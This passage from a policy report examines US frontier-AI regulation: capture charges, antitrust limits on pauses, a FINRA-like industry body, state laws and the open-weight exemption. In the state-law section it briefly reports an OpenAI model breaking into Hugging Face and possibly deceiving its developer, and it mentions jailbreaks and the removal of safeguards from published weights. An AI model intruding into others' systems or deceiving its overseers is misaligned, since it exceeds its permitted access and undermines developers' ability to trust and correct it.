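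Finally, approval rules favor incumbents, which can keep selling their existing models while they wait for approval of new ones. This concern is serious for the MONITOR Act's license but much weaker for Anthropic's draft, which lets developers launch models without prior approval.

### How well the charge holds up

Anthropic's supporters can reply that most startups would fall outside its thresholds. The company's figures support this, since a business that spends $1 billion a year on AI research is not small. For such a business, a $20 million compliance program would equal 2% of the research budget, and the price of chips would be a far greater barrier to competitors. The Institute for Security and Technology describes audits and tests as a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the frontier tier, but it was writing about OpenAI's blueprint, which sets no threshold.

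They can also correctly point out that the rules would apply to Anthropic first, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require. Stronger evidence against the charge is that Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with a company's global revenue, while the FRONTIER Act sets a flat daily maximum. Anthropic would have had little reason to ask for larger fines on itself if its main aim were to burden smaller rivals.

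In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, and presented this as a consequence the company was willing to accept.

The complaint that Anthropic's draft is too weak counts against Sacks's version of the charge, but not against the charge of regulatory capture in general. An industry can also capture regulation by getting a mild law passed before a strict one. The October draft would override some state rules, let evaluators certify themselves and never allow Commerce to set standards for them, so only Congress could tighten the system. These provisions would help established developers whether or not the provisions kept other companies out.

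The second accusation has better support than the first. Anthropic said publicly what it wanted in the June framework, and the draft it sent to Congress is weaker in several ways that favor developers. Comparing the two documents does not show why. Hashim thinks the draft reflects a capricious government's targeting of the company. After the June order, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved even if it cared nothing about its competitors.

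### Evidence from cement and online privacy

Release rules for AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition, but economists have studied regulation in other industries. In a 2012 paper in *Econometrica*, Stephen Ryan examined how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act affected American cement producers. He used about two decades of plant data to estimate the costs of entering the market, expanding and operating before and after the amendments. He then simulated how the industry would have developed without them.

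Ryan found that the amendments significantly raised the cost of entry, and that producers and consumers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion. An ordinary estimate of compliance costs would have shown existing cement companies losing money, but Ryan found that they gained because fewer competitors entered the market.

The AI industry also has few companies and high entry costs, so the cement result is a warning. But cement is expensive to transport, so one fewer plant can leave a whole region with less competition. An AI developer can serve customers almost anywhere, and American companies also face competition from foreign open-weight models. The biggest difference is that a new cement plant had to meet the requirements before it sold anything, while Anthropic's thresholds exempt a developer until it is large. Requiring a license for every model above a compute threshold would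 be much closer to the cement rules.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the effects of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, in a 2023 paper in *Management Science*. They tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of these vendors for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors, and a measure of market concentration rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 these changes had faded overall, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

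The privacy law applied to small companies as well as large ones, so the study does not measure how well an exemption for small companies works. It does show that a rule can lead customers to shift their business to large companies. If customers came to expect an outside evaluator's report, a small developer could end up paying for one even if the law did not require it.

Regulation does not always have this effect. In a 2018 paper in *Economic Policy*, Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok compared American industries by how much federal regulation applied to them and found little sign that regulation explained the long decline in new businesses. The average rule probably matters much less than one that imposes a large cost before a company can make its first sale.

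### Lobbying and agreements to delay releases

Even if Anthropic were lobbying purely to hurt its competitors, antitrust law would probably allow it. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned together for laws that would harm trucking companies. The Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, does not forbid joint efforts to influence legislation, whatever the motive.

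The Court applied the same principle to officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). A union and large coal companies had asked the secretary of labor for a high minimum wage, which smaller mines would struggle to pay, on certain government coal contracts. The request was lawful, and Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing almost exactly the same thing.

A company can lose this protection if it uses a government process merely to obstruct a rival, for example by filing baseless objections to every license application. The protection also may not cover efforts to influence private standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private association's meeting with 230 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of its model safety code. The Court refused to protect them, even though many governments routinely adopted the code. An industry-run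 AI standards body, such as the one Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed, would have to guard against similar behavior.

Agreements between competitors to delay releases are much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without asking whether there was a good reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this rule to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their plan, a developer whose model failed a danger test would stop work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until they understood the problem.

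If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract, a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove an illegal agreement.

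Safety might not be a defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

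A president's encouragement would not make such an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that federal employees' knowledge or tacit approval of price-fixing gave the oil companies no immunity. The September accord that six companies signed with President Trump appears fairly safe, because its announced terms concern internal controls and audits. A side agreement among the same companies to hold back their next models would be far riskier.

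A law would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring with each other. If Congress enacted Amodei's waiting period, Anthropic and OpenAI could both observe it without making an agreement. Antitrust law therefore gives a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down a reason to lobby for a common rule, but a developer that wanted protection from competitors would also lobby for one.

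## A self-regulatory body for AI companies modeled on FINRA

A self-regulatory organization is a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules under the supervision of a government agency. Supporters of one for AI usually cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers, as an example. They hope it would address two problems. Competing developers that agree to hold back their models risk an antitrust suit, and officials often know less about those models than the companies do. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was helping to develop another version inside the Trump administration.

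### How FINRA controls entry to the brokerage business

FINRA is a nonprofit corporation with about 3,200 member firms, whose fees pay most of its costs. It inspects brokers, writes rules for them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can approve, edit or veto its rules, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

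Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out. Before then, a broker could choose not to join and be regulated directly by the SEC. Today most brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm cannot open if FINRA rejects it and must close if FINRA expels it. A new firm must show, among other things, that it has enough capital and qualified staff. FINRA normally has 180 days to decide on an application. A rejected firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

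Because brokers' competitors help run FINRA, federal law forbids it to discriminate unfairly between brokers or to burden competition more than the law's purposes require. Congress could further protect AI developers by reviving a choice brokers had before 1983, when they could be overseen directly by a government agency instead of joining the industry body. A startup that distrusted a body its competitors help run could then ask an agency to test its model, though the agency would need its own testers.

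### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis's plan calls for a federally overseen standards body funded mostly by the industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Less capable models would be exempt.

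Developers would at first share their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would amount to a licensing system run mostly by a private body.

The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers, and might also look for signs of deception. The body would update them perhaps every three months. It would consult the developers when designing the first tests, but later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

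The benchmarks measure ability rather than computing power, so a startup would not know whether its model was covered until after training it. The body could also change the threshold a few months later.

Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. Such coordination would probably require an antitrust exemption.

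Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body operating "before year-end". OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the plan. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. His company's October draft, however, would have a judge decide whether to block a release.

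### The Bessent plan and what became of it

Bloomberg reported on July 17 that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models and report to the SEC. The story, which Claims Journal (2026) reprinted, relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The story did not specify what the tests would be, who would pay for them or what the SEC would do.

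Financial firms would have helped AI companies set the safety standards. That could have been a useful check, since banks stand to lose a lot from AI-assisted hacking and have less reason than developers to want an easy test. But a bank that relied on one developer's models might accept a standard that suited that developer.

A draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization circulated inside the Trump administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft had failed to win enough support within the administration.

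In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan says it is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, but the companies had not explained how it would enforce anything. The six companies in the White House accord must hire their auditors by December 31, so the new body may start too late to certify the first ones.

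This is much closer to an ordinary trade association than to FINRA, because a developer could refuse to join and still release its models. A nonmember could still lose business if large customers began to insist on the body's certificate. The *Allied Tube* ruling on plastic conduit suggests that members who rigged the standard could face an antitrust suit.

### Who would join, vote and pay

The most detailed design is in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas had proposed such a body in April, before Google or Hassabis took up the idea. Any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The supervising agency would update that threshold instead of the body itself, because existing members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage.

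Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Thomas defends this by arguing that Congress would never allow a Chinese company, for example, to test Mythos's hacking skills. The same rule would also subject French and British developers to standards that their American competitors helped write.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas also wants independent members to outnumber industry members, by two or three. Each new independent member would need majority support from both groups, so that the industry would respect the result. But this would let industry members reject anyone they expected to be troublesome. If there were nine industry members, five could block any candidate.

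In his design, developers would jointly elect the board's industry members instead of each getting a seat. Elections make sense for FINRA, which has thousands of members and reserves some seats for small firms. If only six or eight companies train frontier models, nearly all of them could end up on the board, and a newcomer would have one vote against several established competitors.

Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so 200 of them would cost $200 million a year, not including computing power. To avoid depending on developers' fees, he would charge the companies that sell computing power. If they sold $300 billion worth a year, a 0.1% charge would raise $300 million. This would make the body less dependent on any one developer, though perhaps by less than he hopes, because the companies charged would include Google, which trains frontier models, and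 Amazon, which invests in Anthropic.

### How the body could refuse or expel a developer

Thomas would keep the staff who enforce the rules separate from those who design the tests. The body would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Every covered model, even one deployed only internally, would have to pass a set of safety tests. If a developer disputed the result, the two sides would first try to agree on a fix. The developer could then get a formal hearing and appeal to the board, the supervising agency and a federal court.

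These appeals would be slow for a small company. A lab that spends $100 million a year would spend about $33 million during a four-month appeal, even if it won. Board members from those competitors should not hear the appeal, but even independent members would rely on tests that the competitors had helped design.

Expelling a developer would usually be a strange punishment, because it would take working products away from customers, as the June shutdown did, even if only one new model was dangerous. Thomas would leave suspensions and large fines to the supervising agency and have the body itself use lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring.

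The agency would also approve the body's budget and rules. The SEC can already "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would let the AI agency order the body to write a rule by a deadline, and impose its own rule if the body's response was inadequate. Without that power, the members could write one lenient set of rules and decline to add to it.

### What would need an act of Congress

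The SEC's power over FINRA comes from laws about securities brokers. Anthropic's stock market listing allows the SEC to regulate what the company tells investors, but does not let the SEC or a private body decide whether its models are safe to release. Bessent's plan could therefore have started as a voluntary arrangement, but an executive order could not have given it FINRA's power to decide who may do business.

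Thomas agrees that Congress would have to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. It would also have to create a permanent antitrust exemption for safety work and a supervising agency, which he would build from CAISI's staff. He argues that the president could start sooner by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act. The Act's section on voluntary agreements does not expire, unlike its main powers, and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

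Agencies could then buy AI services only from developers that followed the agreed standards. A company that refused would lose government sales but could still release its models. The disadvantage is that the founding companies would write the first rules. Thomas expects those rules to last, which he sees as a reason for developers to join early.

### Can a private body use public power?

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected especially to giving companies power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law that let coal producers propose minimum prices but left the decision to a government commission. Courts have since generally allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry if a public agency stays in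 charge.

The federal appeals court in Washington applied this principle to FINRA in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). Alpine, a small broker, had raised a customer fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to stop charging such fees in the meantime. FINRA then accused Alpine of disobeying and began a faster proceeding that could have led to its expulsion before the SEC reviewed the case.

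The court ruled two to one that expelling Alpine without prior SEC review probably violated the Constitution, because Alpine might go out of business before any public official had considered the merits. FINRA could continue its hearing but could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not question FINRA's ordinary rules or fines. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

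Later that month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help calculate the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies because a federal agency made the final decision. It then told two appeals courts to reconsider their rulings on a private body that regulates horse racing. One court had upheld the body's enforcement powers, while the other had struck them down because federal officials reviewed the body's decisions only afterward.

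An AI body that expelled a developer without government review would have much the same legal problem as FINRA. It is less clear whether that problem also arises when the body refuses to approve a new model. Alpine could keep trading during the SEC's review, but a developer that kept selling its new model during a review would be selling one that had failed a safety test. The court did not decide whether a company still waiting for permission must also get government review before a refusal takes effect.

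Congress could make the body's result a recommendation that the supervising agency has a few days to confirm. The Washington Examiner article also proposes that a federal supervisor review serious penalties before they take effect. But the agency would need enough experts to judge the recommendation for itself, so a private body would save the government less work than its supporters hope.

The board's independence is also vulnerable. Thomas likes the model partly because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies but could not dismiss a private board. If the government permanently appointed most of the board, a court might treat the body as part of the government, and the president could then claim control over it. If the industry chose the board, the board's power over competitors would look more like the coal producers' power in *Carter*.

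### FINRA's record on expertise and capture

The strongest arguments for a private body are its expertise and speed. Law professor Kevin Frazier argues that the government knows less than the developers and changes its rules too slowly (paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Other countries might also trust an independent body's tests more than the US government's. However, Frazier warns that self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways.

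The worst example of dealers' influence over their regulator comes from FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which also owned the Nasdaq stock market. In the early 1990s, dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of them. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement and to give people outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

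The public majority on FINRA's board is partly a result of that scandal, but it has not prevented other failures. In 2009 a committee of the board found that examiners had missed chances to uncover the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. The SEC also failed to catch Madoff, despite receiving detailed complaints about him, so FINRA's failures are weak evidence that a public regulator would have done better.

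Discipline of individual brokers has also been mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had records of misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. FINRA had collected and published the records the study used, but many firms hired these advisers anyway.

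In *Financial Crises Teach Us ...*, Steele (2026) concludes from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. ARI goes further and argues that companies which might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". FINRA's history mostly supports Steele's position. Developers' engineers are probably the best people to help write a test for hacking skills, but their expertise is a poor reason to let their employers decide who passes.

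An AI body would also be harder for outsiders to check. Christie and Schultz could expose the Nasdaq dealers because they had the price quotes. The AI tests would have to stay secret to be useful, and some of the results would be classified. If the tests favored the companies that helped design them, outside researchers would have very little data to show it.

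## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, and whether Congress should override them

Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (S.B. 315) take effect in January 2027. All three mainly require developers to publish and report information. Legislators in California and New York had first passed stronger bills that banned unsafe releases. The federal proposals differ on whether a state could still enact such a ban.

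### What the three laws require

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. Each law covers any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Their definition of catastrophic risk has the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act's.

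Every covered developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. As in the federal bill, a large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and report regularly on the risks from its internal use of models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the details:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
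|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois audit is the only one of its kind in the country. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, but does not judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers have seldom done formal audits.

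The laws have some gaps. The main fines apply only to large developers, so a company with $100 million in revenue must publish a report on its new model but faces no such fine if it doesn't. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Under the California text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. California's law was in force in July when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. That would depend on whether the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

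Outsiders also have difficulty telling which companies the laws cover. CSIS noted that in May 2026 public estimates put only three models above the compute threshold, all from OpenAI and xAI. The true number is probably higher, since developers rarely publish how much computation they use.

### Whether a state can stop a release

None of the three laws requires state approval before release or lets an official order a developer to withdraw a model. The closest provision is in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, under which a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same rule.

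Both states will publish the names of the companies that file. These may become the first official American lists of companies that have met a legal condition for operating frontier models. But neither law gives officials grounds to reject a complete statement, and a developer that doesn't file would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus the unpaid fees.

The duty to follow a published framework could affect releases more. If a company's framework says it will not release a model with certain dangerous abilities, releasing one breaks state law. But the company writes that rule and can change it. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could loosen the rule, release the model the same day and explain the change a month later.

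A state might also use its older laws. New York's attorney general can ask a judge to stop a business that repeatedly acts illegally, and California's unfair competition law allows similar orders. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, so New York could try this against a developer that refused to file its paperwork or kept violating its own framework. A judge would probably order the developer to comply before ordering it to withdraw a model.

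### The release bans that California and New York dropped

California's S.B. 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation.

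Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose work led to S.B. 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed S.B. 53 exactly a year after the veto.

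S.B. 53 has the same 10^26 threshold, and most of its duties cover only high-revenue companies, so Newsom's objection applies to it at least as well. This suggests that model size was not the main obstacle. S.B. 53 dropped the release ban and the shutdown duty, which developers had strong reasons to oppose. Legislators also removed a requirement for yearly outside audits that would have started in 2030.

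New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought a court order, or fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

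The bill would not have required developers to get approval before deploying a model. The attorney general would have had to learn of the danger and persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable, a term the bill did not define. The ban also covered much of a developer's own use of its model, because the bill defined "deploy" to include use inside the company for anything other than developing and testing models. But it might not have covered the jailbreak that led to June's export-control order. Apart from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the bill dealt only with crimes that a model committed without meaningful human involvement, and the jailbreak let a person use the model to find and exploit flaws.

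Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment removed the ban and the court orders, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and narrowed the definition of "deploy" to giving outsiders access. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

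Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after its own signing, so the ban seems to have been in force for about eight days that month, and nobody appears to have used it.

### How one state's rule can reach the whole country

New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Developers normally offer hosted models nationwide, and about a fifth of Americans live in California, New York and Illinois. A developer could block users in those states by location, but it would lose those customers and annoy national companies with offices in New York or Chicago. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard instead.

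Following a state disclosure rule nationwide takes little extra work, since people in Ohio can read a framework published for California. A release ban would be much more disruptive. If a New York judge had blocked a model under the 2025 text, the developer would have had to cut off New Yorkers or withdraw the model everywhere. It might have chosen to withdraw the model to avoid maintaining separate products, in which case one state judge's ruling would have kept the model from the whole country.

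The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that this clause also limits state laws that burden such commerce, even when Congress has not acted, a principle known as the dormant commerce clause. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that proposals in California and New York risked violating this principle because their costs outside the state far outweighed their local benefits. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

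The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Court rejected the farmers' challenge, ruling that a law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses elsewhere operate. Courts are more suspicious of laws that favor local companies over out-of-state ones, but the three AI laws apply the same thresholds to both.

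The objection also looks weaker now than when Perault and Ramaswamy made it in September 2025. New York has since dropped the release ban from its bill, and publishing a safety framework burdens interstate commerce much less than withdrawing a model. If New York restored the ban, its best defense would be to apply it only to users in the state, because an order that also stopped sales in other states would be far more vulnerable to challenge. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have struck down any of the three laws on these grounds.

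### Federal attempts to override state law

In mid-2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule. Despite the order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois enacted its law the following July.

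The June 2026 House draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws permanently, but only on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which account for most of what the three states require. As described, the override would not have covered a state ban on unsafe releases, so states could arguably have revived the stricter measures they had dropped. A developer could still have argued in court that such a ban conflicted with the federal emergency procedure.

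OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's draft and the stalled Senate talks also included overrides, but by December the leading bills (the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act) would all leave stronger state laws in force. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could get federal approval for a model and still be unable to offer it in a state that banned it. Without an override, developers also have less reason to support a federal law, since a single set of rules was much of the benefit to them.

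### One national rule or a federal minimum

Supporters of an override want Congress to set one rule that states cannot exceed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, but most had nothing to do with frontier models, so the count is weak evidence of the cost of the three laws discussed here.

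The cost of complying with several state laws is fairly low so far. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and Latham & Watkins thinks existing compliance programs will need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. California and New York can also reduce duplication by letting developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole law if that rule included comparable audits.

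The case for one national rule is much stronger for release decisions. If several states required approval, each had a 90% chance of finishing its review on time, and their delays were independent, a developer would have a 73% chance of launching nationwide on schedule with three such states and a 35% chance with ten. States also lack the NSA's classified information about hacking. And voters in Texas cannot remove a California official who keeps a model from them.

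Opponents of overriding state laws argue that Congress should set a minimum standard and let states go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its cosigners urged senators in September not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". States can also act when the federal government does not. At the signing of the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that many federal politicians were "captive to special interests", as quoted by the Springfield Business Journal.

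CSIS describes the states as test beds for federal policy, and the federal bills partly support this. The July FRONTIER Act copied New York's 72-hour deadline and its rule against operating without a disclosure statement, and like Illinois's law, it required a yearly audit. But the state laws had barely been tried. New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force, and California's first public summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so the states have not yet shown which rules make models safer.

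*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulation should start with required transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This rapid change is also a reason to let states keep experimenting with disclosure, since a bad reporting rule in one state does limited damage.

A sensible compromise would therefore put release decisions under federal control and let states require more disclosure. The July FRONTIER Act did nearly the opposite. Under such a compromise, federal officials might ignore a dangerous model, perhaps because they favored its developer, and no state could then stop it. Congress could reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general ask a federal court for an order blocking the model nationwide, under the same standard of evidence that federal officials have to meet.

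## The exemption for open-weight models

The White House's secret testing framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption on August 5, citing three unnamed people who knew the policy. Open-weight releases are the only kind that a later order cannot undo. Most of the best open models come from China, where American release rules have little effect.

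### What the framework exempts

Axios, which also relied on unnamed sources, reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those abilities or risks, but it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described the exemption as covering American open models. SmarterX, an AI education company, cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese open models appear to be exempt too. Their exemption makes little practical difference, because the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was never likely to volunteer its models for American government testing.

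The definition is ambiguous because every open model is closed until its developer publishes it. If Meta were testing a powerful model that it planned to publish in a month, officials could plausibly argue that the framework covered it. The sentence about open models applies only after release, so it does not resolve whether the framework covers them before then.

The administration does not appear to have explained the exemption in public. Ramkumar presented it as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation. According to TechCentral.ie, the likely aim was to help the United States compete with China. Lobbying may also have played a part. On July 24, 32 technology companies and industry groups urged policymakers not to restrict open models too early, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive,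 Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the following week. Nvidia publishes open models and sells the chips that run other companies' models. The exemption became public on August 4, but the timing alone does not show that the lobbying caused it.

Some large companies that publish open models, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, attended the August 4 briefing. But the text was already final, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that attendees could not photograph it. The White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the talks, so a startup whose only product is an open model probably had no say in a rule that favors it.

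The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the briefing they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). As of early December, the White House does not appear to have announced this change.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte. Once the developer publishes it, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in a little over two hours. An official who signs a blocking order the next morning can make the developer and the main hosting sites delete their copies, but cannot find all the others.

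Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans on abusive users all depend on control over access. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often reverse that training. Anthropic fixed the jailbreak in Fable 5 by putting a new classifier in front of the model. If it had published the weights, anyone who wanted to misuse the model could have run it without the classifier.

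Anyone can download a model's weights once they are published, so a developer can have a trusted-partner stage only before publication. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American testers examined its hacking skills in between. A law could require a longer interval, but the government would lose its control on the day of publication.

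The largest models need expensive servers, which still limits who can use them. But a criminal can rent those servers, and similar performance is soon available on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the performance of the best models within a year.

### How the federal bills would treat publication

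The July House text of the FRONTIER Act clearly covers publishing a model's weights. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination ...". It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that launched a hosted model in March and published its weights in June might therefore have to make a second disclosure.

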